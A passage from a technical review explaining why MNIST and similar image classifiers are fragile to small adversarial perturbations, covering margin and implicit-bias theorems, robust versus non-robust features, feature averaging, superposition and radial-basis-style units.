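In practice, a linear classifier has an added constant $b$ as well as its weights $w$, and gradient descent treats $b$ as one more weight. By the theorem for logistic regression, training then minimises the size of $w$ and $b$ together, although only $w$ affects the distance to the boundary. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can make the margin far smaller than it needs to be.

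A case with one training point per class shows how. Let (11, 1) belong to the positive class and (9, 1) to the negative class. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. Training instead approaches the solution of

$$\min\; w_1^2 + w_2^2 + b^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad 11w_1 + w_2 + b \ge 1, \quad 9w_1 + w_2 + b \le -1.$$

1. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives $2w_1 \ge 2$. The smallest solution has $w_1 = 1$.
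2. Both conditions then require $w_2 + b = -10$.
3. The cheapest way to reach −10 is to split it equally, so $w_2 = b = -5$.
4. The weights are (1, −5), with a length of $\sqrt{26}$, so the margin is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.196.

The second coordinate equals 1 for both points, like the constant input that multiplies $b$, so gradient descent updates the two weights identically and gives each half of the offset. The resulting boundary still passes halfway between the points, but it is tilted so far that a small change to the second coordinate, which never varies in the training data, can move a point across it. The margin falls even further in the maximum norm, from 1 to 1/6.

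The general theorem covers two classes that a linear classifier can separate. Suppose that in certain mutually perpendicular directions, every training point has the same coordinate $\Delta_k$. Scale the classifier so that the lowest score in the positive class exceeds the highest score in the negative class by 2, and write $B$ for its added constant. If the best possible margin is $\gamma$, cross-entropy training gives a margin of at most

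$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma^2} + B^2\sum_k \Delta_k^2}}.$$

In the example, $\gamma = 1$, $B = -5$ and the only shared coordinate is 1, so the bound equals the actual margin.

The problem depends on the position of the data. Subtracting (10, 1) from both points moves them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and training then finds the best boundary. On MNIST, the border pixels that are black in every training image are all 0, so they add nothing to the sum. The theorem therefore matters more for the later layers of a network, where the features may share non-zero values.

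Nar and colleagues looked for such features in the last hidden layer of a four-layer convolutional network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. With gradient descent and momentum, the features occupied only two of the layer's 84 dimensions. With the Adam optimiser or with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input, 20 dimensions held almost all the variation. These results make a small margin in the last hidden layer likely, but that margin is measured in the layer's features, not in pixels.

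### Training on differences

In the example, the difference between the two points is (2, 0), which has no trace of the shared coordinate. Nar and colleagues therefore propose differential training, which applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes. For a linear classifier, they minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} \log\big(1 + e^{-w\cdot(x_i - y_j)}\big)$$

over all pairs of a point $x_i$ from one class and a point $y_j$ from the other. They prove that the weights then converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution. Training leaves out the added constant, which they choose afterwards to put the boundary midway between the classes.

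This loss did not produce a large margin in the input space when applied to the features of a deep network. A squared version, which pushes the difference between each pair's scores towards 1, did produce one, possibly because gradient descent on a squared error tends to find features that change more slowly with the input. The improvement may therefore come as much from the squared error as from the use of pairs.

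A network trained with the squared version to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10 reached 94.65% accuracy on unaltered test images, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy. It was also much more accurate under PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nearly the same results on training and test images. Both attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could account for part of the gain under attack.

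### One perturbation for every image

A network can have a large parameter-space margin and a small input-space margin even without a badly placed added constant. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, every stationary point of the margin problem is a fragile network, although a robust one exists. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output, whose sign decides between two classes.

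They assume that each training image is a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and that different images are nearly perpendicular. The robust network has one hidden unit for each training image. If no two images have an inner product above $cd$ in absolute value, with $c$ below 1, unit $j$ has

$$w_j = \frac{2x_j}{d(1-c)}, \qquad b_j = -\frac{1+c}{1-c}.$$

Each hidden unit's input is 1 on its own training image and at most −1 on every other, so the unit switches on only for that image. Its output weight is +1 or −1, depending on the image's label. Changing the network's answer for a training image takes a perturbation of L2 norm greater than $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt{d}$, which grows at the same rate as the distance between images.

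An extreme case shows why margin maximisation works against this design. Suppose the network has 784 inputs and is trained on 784 images, split evenly between two classes. Each image has a different pixel set to 28 and all its other pixels set to 0. The table compares the robust network, which has thresholds, with a variant that has none.

| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit $j$ | $2x_j/784$ | $x_j/784$ |
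| Added constant | −1 | 0 |
| Output on training images | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| L2 perturbation needed for an error | about 14 | at most 2.83 |
| Change per pixel needed for an error | about 14 | at most 0.14 |

Without thresholds, every image lies at the point where all the other units switch on. Raising each of the 392 pixels that belong to the opposite class by 0.14 turns on 392 units slightly, and together they lower the output from 1 to −1. With thresholds, none of these units would switch on.

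Both networks fit the training data equally well, but thresholds require larger weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. When these factors are chosen to minimise the sum of the squared weights and constants, that sum is about 1,572 with thresholds and 56 without. The fragile network's normalised margin is therefore about 28 times larger. Thresholds make the weights larger without improving accuracy on unaltered images, which may be one reason why standard training does not produce the ones in the first layer of Mądry's robust network.

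The theorem covers $m$ training images, a proportion of at least $c$ in each class (a different constant from the one above), and inner products of at most $p$ in absolute value. If

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

then at every stationary point a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, changes the answer for every training image. The attacker subtracts $z$ from images of the positive class and adds it to those of the negative class. The norm of $z$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/(c^2 m)}$. With nearly perpendicular images and about as many images as inputs, this norm stays bounded as $d$ grows, while the robust network withstands perturbations that grow as $\sqrt{d}$.

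The proof uses the fact that at a stationary point, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training images:

1. Every training image has a gap of exactly 1.
2. Subtracting $z$ from an image of the positive class does not increase the input to any unit with a positive output weight.
3. The same step first brings every unit with a negative output weight to the point of switching on, then raises their combined contribution by at least 2.
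4. The output therefore falls from 1 to −1 or below.

The vector depends only on the training data, so it would fool every network of this kind that training might produce. That matches the transfer of perturbations between MNIST networks described earlier. However, $z$ is a weighted sum of training images, like the weights of a linear SVM. Charles and colleagues tried SVM perturbations on MNIST networks and found that these perturbations did little more harm than noise, so the shared direction in the theorem is probably not the main weakness of those networks.

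With 784 inputs, the limit on the number of training images is at most 261, and it is that high only if the images are exactly perpendicular. MNIST has 60,000, and images of the same digit overlap heavily. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets of up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ still changed the answer for every point whose gap was within 10% of the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. The perturbation required was almost the same size for networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units.

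Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new test points and much larger training sets. They replace the single images with $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. In their setting, the trained network classifies new points accurately, but a perturbation of norm about $\sqrt{d/k}$ can fool it, even though a robust network with one unit per cluster exists. The trained network responds to the directions of all the clusters at once, which is related to the feature averaging discussed in the next section.

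MNIST is far from meeting even these conditions. With 784 inputs and perpendicular clusters, each centred 28 from the origin with a radius of about 1, the conditions allow only two clusters. MNIST has ten digits, and the images of each digit vary far more than a radius of about 1 allows.

### A boundary that improves too slowly

Implicit bias does not always lead to a fragile network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a case in which it leads to the best possible boundary. The network has one input and two ReLU units:

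$$\Phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x + b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x + b_2).$$

The classifier has to separate the point −1 from the point 1, so the best boundary is at 0 and has a margin of 1. The paper proves that gradient descent on the exponential loss converges to this boundary once both points are on the correct side, but that for almost every starting point the gap between the margin and 1 shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

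Late in training, the first unit responds only to the point 1 and the second only to −1. The boundary is then at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as $\ln t$. If both added constants start at zero, the boundary begins in the best position once the weights have the right signs, but training moves it away before slowly bringing it back.

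With a common random initialization, the numerator settles at 1 or more in about 10% of the runs that learn the task. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of its best position then requires a denominator of about 100, which would take more than $10^{40}$ steps. A fairly good margin takes far fewer steps. With a numerator of 1 and the step size of 0.05 used in the simulations, the margin is above 0.9 after a million steps. Such slow convergence can't by itself explain a network that fails on nearly every image.

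The choice of hidden unit can also change which solution training reaches. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal (2025) that gradient flow finds robust shallow networks on clustered data if the units use a polynomial version of the ReLU.

### From the theorems to MNIST

The margin theorems describe what happens after a network has fitted every training image, but standard MNIST networks are already vulnerable before that. Lyu and Li's network needed about 100 passes through the data to reach 100% training accuracy at a constant learning rate. Hummel and colleagues trained theirs for only two passes, yet PGD at 0.3 made it misclassify nearly every image. The final direction of the weights can't cause errors that appear so early, although the same tendency toward small weights may already affect training.

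These theorems measure the boundary's distance in the L2 norm, but even the largest possible L2 margin would not guarantee robustness at 0.3 per pixel. The boundary must cross the line segment between any two images of different digits, so at least one of them is within half their L2 distance of it. A change of 0.3 per pixel can have about that L2 length, which is enough to reach the boundary from many images with any classifier. The robust networks described earlier succeed because the attacker can't concentrate this large L2 change on a few pixels.

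The proofs of fragility also concern two classes and one hidden layer, whereas MNIST networks separate ten digits and usually have several hidden layers. Lyu and Li's theorem covers deep networks and ten classes, but without a bound on $\beta$ it implies nothing about distances in pixels. The theory therefore shows that fitting the training data with small weights can produce fragile networks when robust ones exist, but it is still unproven that this happens on MNIST.

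### Training with other losses

Networks trained without softmax or cross-entropy can also fail under these perturbations, which suggests that cross-entropy is not the main cause. Agrawal and colleagues trained sigmoid networks with squared error, and the networks' accuracy fell from 96.88% on unaltered test digits to 0.71% under FGSM at 0.3 and 0.11% under I-FGSM.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The hidden units differ from those of the ReLU networks, so the loss is not the only thing that changed. Squared error on a sigmoid output also saturates, so an example's influence on training still fades once the network classifies it well, as it does with cross-entropy. The experiment therefore does not test whether that fading is harmful. The same paper describes a third type of unit that resisted both attacks after training with squared error, so the design of the units can matter more than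 the choice between these losses.

Elsayed and colleagues put the distance to the boundary directly into the loss. For each wrong digit $k$, they add a penalty of

$$\max\left(0,\; \gamma + \frac{z_k(x) - z_y(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_k(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)\|_q}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the desired margin. For an image the network classifies correctly, the fraction is minus the first-order distance to the boundary with that digit. The penalty is therefore zero if the estimated distance is at least $\gamma$. For perturbations limited in the maximum norm, the denominator uses the L1 norm. Unlike cross-entropy, this penalty doesn't fall when all the logits grow by the same factor.

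Convolutional networks trained on MNIST with a large-margin loss, plus some cross-entropy to speed up training, reached 99.4% accuracy on unaltered digits, the same as with cross-entropy alone. Under attack, they beat common baselines by up to 21%, and networks with the margin penalty at every layer did better than those with it only at the input.

The 21% gain is the largest in any of the paper's MNIST comparisons, so it is not typical. The loss also relies on the slope at the original image, which can be misleading if the slope changes sharply inside the 0.3 box.

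In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Pang and colleagues replaced softmax cross-entropy with a loss that trains the network to place each image's features near a fixed centre for its class. This made the network harder to attack by the usual methods but did not make it robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later designed an attack for this loss in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero.

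The most successful MNIST defences kept cross-entropy but changed what they computed it on. PGD training applies it to attacked images, and interval training applies it to the worst-case logits in each box. Cross-entropy can therefore produce a robust boundary when it covers the whole box. Standard training fails largely because it computes the loss only on unaltered images.

Nar and colleagues object that adversarial training with cross-entropy only enlarges each training point, and that the boundary will still lie close to the enlarged points. Schott and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.34 per pixel for Mądry's network, which fits this prediction because it is just beyond the 0.3 used in training.

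## Which image features the network relies on

Two networks can fit the training digits equally well while relying on different features of the images. According to several accounts, standard networks fail at 0.3 per pixel because standard training leads them to rely on patterns that predict the digit well in unaltered images but that small changes can reverse.

### Robust and non-robust features

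The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, they call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature, and scale it to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation of every image:

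$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the second condition for every $\gamma$. The standard training objective favors neither robust nor non-robust features, since both lower the loss on unaltered images.

The same ink can be a robust or a non-robust feature, depending on the function applied to it. For example, suppose a pixel is always fully black or fully white, and has ink in 60% of 3s and 40% of 7s. Here $y = 1$ for a 3, there are equally many images of each digit, and the example omits the rescaling, which does not affect the signs.

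1. The correlation of the pixel's brightness with the label is $(0.6 - 0.4)/2 = 0.1$, so the brightness is useful.
2. The attacker darkens the pixel by 0.3 in the 60% of 3s that have ink there, and brightens it by 0.3 in the 60% of 7s that do not. This lowers the correlation by 0.18, to −0.08, so the brightness is non-robust.
3. Rounding the pixel to 0 or 1 first removes the attacker's changes. The correlation stays at 0.1, and the rounded pixel is a robust feature.

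A pixel's raw brightness is robust to perturbations of 0.3 only if the two digits being compared differ by more than 43 percentage points in how often they have ink at that pixel. A network can therefore fail on MNIST because of how it uses ordinary strokes, even if it relies only on patterns that people can see. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) treats MNIST as a special case because thresholding the input is enough to resist small changes.

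*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that in CIFAR-10 photographs, too, non-robust features respond to patterns entangled with those behind robust features. For example, the texture of a dog's nose may be one component of a feature that identifies the whole dog.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

To find out whether non-robust features carry real information about the classes, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features matched the labels:

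1. Train a standard network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. A person still sees the original object, so the label looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a set of animal photographs sorted into broad groups such as dogs and birds. It chose each image's target label either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label.

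| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. Under the fixed rule, the visible shapes are paired with the wrong class throughout training, so a network that relied on them would get nearly every test image wrong. With random targets, robust features might leak a little information about the target class, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind.

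The experiment is causal evidence that non-robust features are enough for a fairly accurate classifier, but it doesn't show that every adversarial perturbation consists of them. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but give a new one nothing useful to learn, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

A second experiment removed non-robust features instead. For each training image, the researchers took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until it produced the same response as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network given standard training on the altered images had good accuracy on the original test set, both with and without an attack. When the researchers built the images from a standard network's responses, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.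 Changing the training data alone therefore changed how robust a network became under standard training.

Neither experiment used MNIST. An experiment that relabelled MNIST digits after perturbations of 0.3 would also be harder to interpret, because changes that large can alter the digit people see. A new network might then learn from visible strokes of the target digit.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) comes closer to this report's setting because it uses MNIST and a perturbation budget of 0.3. It applies the second method, building one set of images from a standard network's responses and another from an adversarially trained network's. It then tracks how well an 18-layer network learns robust and non-robust features during training. Under standard training, the network mostly learned the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed them and strengthened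 the robust ones.

This agrees with the account, but part of the result may come from the method itself. The "non-robust" images are built to reproduce a standard network's responses, so another standard network would probably handle them well whatever they contained. The experiment also changes the training method rather than the features themselves, so it doesn't show how much of the collapse those features cause.

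### Why relabelling can work

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, explain the relabelling result for a network with one hidden layer. They assume nearly perpendicular training images and very long training, as several of the margin theorems do. The network's decision boundary is then linear, and its answer for an image $z$ is the sign of

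$$\sum_n \lambda_n y_n (x_n \cdot z), \qquad \lambda_n > 0.$$

The most harmful L2 perturbation of a given length is proportional to $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, with the sign set by the target class. It is a weighted sum of training images, although it looks like noise.

The boundary of a second network trained on the relabelled images has two parts. One comes from the images under their new labels, and the other is a multiple of the first network's boundary. With random labels, the contributions to the first part largely cancel as the number of images grows, so the second part determines the network's answer for most new images.

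Under these assumptions, the feature account and the linear one are compatible, because the harmful direction is both the weight vector of a linear boundary and a mixture of class features. However, the theorem does not apply to MNIST, because images of the same digit overlap far too much.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The linear account does not explain why training produces weights with such a large L1 norm. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) offers a reason, using a simple model of the data. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

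Let $p = 0.95$, $d = 784$ and $\eta = 4/28$, or about 0.143. A single weak feature predicts the label $y$ only slightly better than chance, but the sum of all 784, divided by 28, has a mean of $4y$ and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign is almost always right. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.3 against the label, the mean of that scaled sum becomes $-4.4y$.

| Evidence used | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy after shifts of 0.3 |
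|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| All 784 weak features | 99.997% | 0.0005% |

The strong feature is safe because reversing it takes a change of more than 1. The perturbation budget matches MNIST's only because of the numbers chosen here. The weak features have a standard deviation of 1, while the standard deviation of MNIST's pixel values is about 0.31.

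Cross-entropy favours the fragile evidence. With unlimited data, no classifier has a lower loss than one that outputs the true log-odds, which for this model are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\,x_1 + 2\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i = 2.94\,x_1 + 0.286\sum_{i=2}^{785} x_i.$$

The strong feature has the largest single weight, about ten times that of any weak one, but the weak weights have a combined L1 norm of 224. For a typical example with $y = 1$ and $x_1 = 1$, the log-odds are about 35. The attack lowers them by 0.3 times the L1 norm of all the weights, $0.3 \times 227$ or about 68, which leaves them at −33. The best possible classifier for unaltered data has this large L1 norm, so the norm is not a failure of training here.

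Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear support vector machine. If $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975, standard training gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attack with a budget of $2\eta$ reduces it to below 1%. Adversarial training with the same budget sets the weight of every weak feature to zero, because the attacker can reverse the feature's average relation to the label. The resulting classifier has accuracy $p$ with or without the attack.

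The trade-off provably applies to every classifier in this model. At a perturbation budget of $2\eta$, any classifier with at least $1 - \delta$ accuracy on unaltered data has robust accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Unlike in the model, high accuracy on MNIST does not require fragile features. In the same paper, a standard convolutional network scored 99.31% on unaltered digits and 0.00% under attack at 0.3. Training on an equal mixture of unaltered and attacked digits gave 99.17% on unaltered digits and 89.51% under attack, so accuracy on unaltered digits fell by only 0.14 points. The model is more useful for explaining why standard training produces networks that rely on fragile features when a robust alternative is available.

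### Testing the weak-features model on MNIST

Tsipras and colleagues tested the model on a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s, with perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel. Standard training gave 92.10% test accuracy, which fell to 14.95% under attack. The classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. Some of these correlations were probably due to chance, since even a pixel unrelated to the digit will correlate slightly with it in a finite training set.

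For a linear classifier, a pixel should help against the attack only if its correlation with the label, $|\mathbb{E}[y x_i]|$, is at least about the perturbation budget. Consistent with this, adversarial training gave zero weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training was then run on only the most strongly correlated pixels, with weaker ones added step by step. Beyond a certain point, each addition raised accuracy on unaltered images but lowered robustness.

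This is the best causal evidence for any of the feature accounts on MNIST, because the researchers changed the available features directly and kept the training method fixed. They report that a classifier limited to a few strong pixels was more robust than an adversarially trained one. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the printed test accuracies for the adversarially trained classifier, 70.05% without an attack and 74.65% with one, must contain an error.

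Removing weak pixels from a deep network's input might have less effect than removing them from a linear model's, because a deep network can combine strong pixels into new fragile features or apply thresholds that make weak pixels safe. The linear test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it used perturbations of up to 0.2 per pixel rather than 0.3.

### How training merges features

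A network can also turn robust features into a fragile one by adding them. *Feature Averaging* proves that gradient descent does this in a setting close to that of Frei and colleagues. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The centres $\mu_j$ are perpendicular and have length $\sqrt{d}$, and each data point is a centre plus random noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Roughly half the clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights, and training starts from very small random weights.

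After a finite number of steps, the network classifies almost all new points correctly and is close to a multiple of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j \cdot x\Big),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters of the two classes. Every positive unit responds to all the positive clusters at once. The robust alternative, as in the margin theorems, has a separate unit with a threshold for each cluster.

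With $d = 784$, ten clusters (five per class) and no noise, the first sum is 784 and the second is 0 at the centre of a positive cluster. Subtracting a tenth of every positive centre and adding a tenth of every negative one brings both sums to 392, so the classes tie. This change has an L2 norm of about 8.9. In a network whose units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_j \cdot x - 392)$, any change with an L2 norm below 14 leaves the correct unit on and all the others off.

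The difference grows with the number of clusters. With 100 clusters, a change of length 2.8 is enough to bring the merged network to a tie, while the separate units withstand any change shorter than 14. Frei and colleagues found the same $\sqrt{d/k}$ scaling.

The proof requires $d$ to be at least on the order of $k^{10}$, which for ten clusters would suggest around ten billion pixels. Such a high dimension does not seem necessary, since the effect also appeared in simulations with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. More training data did not prevent the effect in those simulations, but the effect depended on small initial weights and a small learning rate.

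### More detailed labels

If merging is the problem, labels that separate the clusters should help. *Feature Averaging* also proves that when each point's label names its cluster, gradient descent learns separate features and the resulting network resists L2 changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. The labels alone do not guarantee this, because a fragile network can fit them too, but gradient descent finds a robust one.

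In the MNIST experiment, researchers trained 18-layer networks to tell odd digits from even ones and compared them with networks trained to identify all ten digits. To get an odd-or-even answer from a ten-digit network, they summed its logits for the odd digits and for the even digits, then took the difference. The ten-digit networks were more robust to PGD as perturbations grew, in both the L2 norm and the maximum norm.

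The experiment changes the labels on purpose, so it is causal evidence that more detailed labels improve accuracy under PGD. It is weaker evidence about merging, which the researchers measured only in the synthetic data and in the final layers of CIFAR-10 networks.

Standard MNIST training already uses ten labels. If each digit formed one cluster, the theorem would imply a robust network, yet networks trained with ten labels still fail at 0.3. Feature averaging can explain this only if it also happens within a digit, for example by averaging the features of 7s with and without a crossbar. Training with labels for such variants and measuring accuracy at 0.3 would test this, but the published comparison uses no more than ten labels.

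### Superposition

Features can also interfere when they have nothing to do with one another. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most images, a network can store more than $n$ of them by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The layer's output is then

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + b, \qquad k > n,$$

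where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its direction. Activating feature $i$ also produces a false signal of $a_i (f_i \cdot f_j)$ for feature $j$.

Suppose that 20 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05. An ordinary image might activate one of them at a strength of 1, producing a false signal of 0.05, which a small threshold can remove. An attacker who raises all 20 by 0.3 produces a false signal of $20 \times 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.3$. The small effects add up linearly across features inside the network, as they do across pixels.

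*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tests the idea in a toy model from Elhage et al. (2022). The model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. It has no classes or softmax. The attack changes the input by a tenth of its average L2 norm to make the reconstruction worse.

One study varied how often each feature was present across 30 models. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it, except for one dip where the model stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the models on attacked inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features stored per unit.

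The toy experiments intervene on both superposition and robustness, but the first intervention is less clean because changing how often features occur also changes the data on which the attack is tested. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the measured effect too small. Some adversarially trained models were also more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the amount cannot be the only factor.

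Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they fitted sparse autoencoders to the layers of existing ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, which had been trained against L2 attacks of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition.

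This experiment manipulates robustness, so it cannot show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable. The measure is also indirect, and a network that ignores fine detail may have less to reconstruct.

### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to store. Elimadi used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 faint, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

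Because Elimadi assigned the features in advance, the experiment shows clearly what adversarial training removes in this model. But the outcome is not very surprising, because at the highest sparsity the attack has an L2 norm of nearly 1, about five times the value of an active faint feature, and leaving such a feature out adds very little to the reconstruction error. The faint features also predict no label, whereas the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues help with classification. Elimadi chose the four sparsity levels from a range where adversarial training was already known to drop more features.

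Neither superposition study used MNIST or attacks limited by the maximum norm. If the superposition account is right, an MNIST network should be more robust at 0.3 when it stores fewer overlapping features, perhaps because its layers are wider. Larger standard networks resist one-step attacks somewhat better, but their accuracy still collapses.

Softmax regression has no hidden layer in which to store features, yet FGSM fools it on almost every MNIST digit. Superposition is therefore not necessary for this kind of failure, although it could make deeper networks more vulnerable.

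### Where the large gradients come from

Most of these accounts propose reasons why input gradients are large, which is compatible with the claim that large gradients make networks vulnerable. In the weak-features model, the input gradient of the log-odds has a large L1 norm, 227, because many faint signals are worth using. Merging has a similar effect, and with 100 clusters it reduces the first-order L2 distance to the boundary from 14 to about 4. The true distance is even shorter, 2.8, because units for the opposite class switch on along the way. Superposition would enlarge gradients by letting many unrelated inputs affect the same feature.

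The relabelling experiment conflicts with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' explanation for the size of the gradients, which starts from random initial weights and the number of pixels. Gradients left over from initialization would contain no information about the classes, so a new network with its own random start could learn nothing from them. The experiment shows that on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, at least part of the harmful direction comes from the data.

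Ilyas and colleagues found a further sign of this when they trained five network designs on relabelled images. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the networks shared non-robust features.

On MNIST, the evidence for a shared origin is less direct. Perturbations made for one network often cause errors in another that was trained on a separate set of digits, which initial weights are unlikely to explain. Initial weights could still account for some of the damage that a perturbation does only to the network it was made for, so both origins may contribute.

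## Networks built from less linear units

If networks fail at 0.3 because their units are too linear, replacing them with less linear ones should help even when training uses only unaltered digits. Researchers have tried this on MNIST with several kinds of unit, most of which measure how far the input lies from a stored point instead of taking a weighted sum.

### Wrong answers with low confidence

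Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network without hidden layers. It gives each digit a centre $\mu$ and computes

$$p = \exp\big(-(x-\mu)^\top B\,(x-\mu)\big),$$

where the matrix $B$ sets how fast the output falls with distance. A weighted sum keeps growing as the image moves along the weights, but this output is high only near the centre.

The RBF network had an error rate of 55.4% under FGSM at 0.25 per pixel, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression, which also has no hidden layers. The RBF network's average confidence was 1.2% on its mistakes and 60.6% on unaltered test images. Confidence can fall that low because the RBF outputs don't have to add up to 1, whereas softmax's ten probabilities do, so the largest is always at least 10%.

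Accuracy depends only on which output is highest, so a wrong answer given with low confidence is still an error. Low confidence helps if the system can decline to answer when every output is below some threshold. An attacker would then need an image that pushes a wrong digit above the threshold, and FGSM does not search for one. The 1.2% is therefore weak evidence of how confident the network's mistakes could be under an attack that does search for such images.

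*Finite Gaussian Neurons*, a dissertation by Grezes (2023), multiplies each ordinary unit's output by a Gaussian that fades with distance from a centre. After long retraining to narrow these Gaussians, a small MNIST network kept about 97% accuracy on new digits, and FGSM never succeeded against it. This result depends on Grezes's definition of a successful attack, which required a wrong digit to receive a probability above 0.5. On attacked images, the network's raw outputs were all zero, even when no pixel had changed by more than 1/255, which is too small a change to see. The network therefore fails at that perturbation under the definition of robust accuracy used in this report.

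Another design changes only the output layer. In *Radial Prediction Layers*, Herta and Voigt (2019) gave each digit $j$ a fixed point $c_j$ and computed its probability from the distance between that point and the network's output vector $o(x)$:

$$p_j = e^{-\beta\|o(x) - c_j\|_2}.$$

Training minimises the distance to the correct point. The network reached 98.80% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 98.78% for softmax, and its accuracy fell much more slowly than softmax's as the FGSM budget grew.

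However, FGSM is a poor test of this layer. The loss is the distance to the correct point, so FGSM pushes the output vector further in whatever direction it already deviates, which need not be towards another digit's point. An attack on the difference between two distances would be a fairer test. The hidden layers are still ordinary, so small changes to many pixels can add up there.

### Taking a maximum over pixels

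Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to train deep RBF networks, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high training error. De Alfaro found a unit that could be stacked in layers, and Agrawal and colleagues later named it the max-of-weighted-distance (MWD) unit:

$$U(x) = \exp\Big(-\max_i \big(u_i(x_i - w_i)\big)^2\Big).$$

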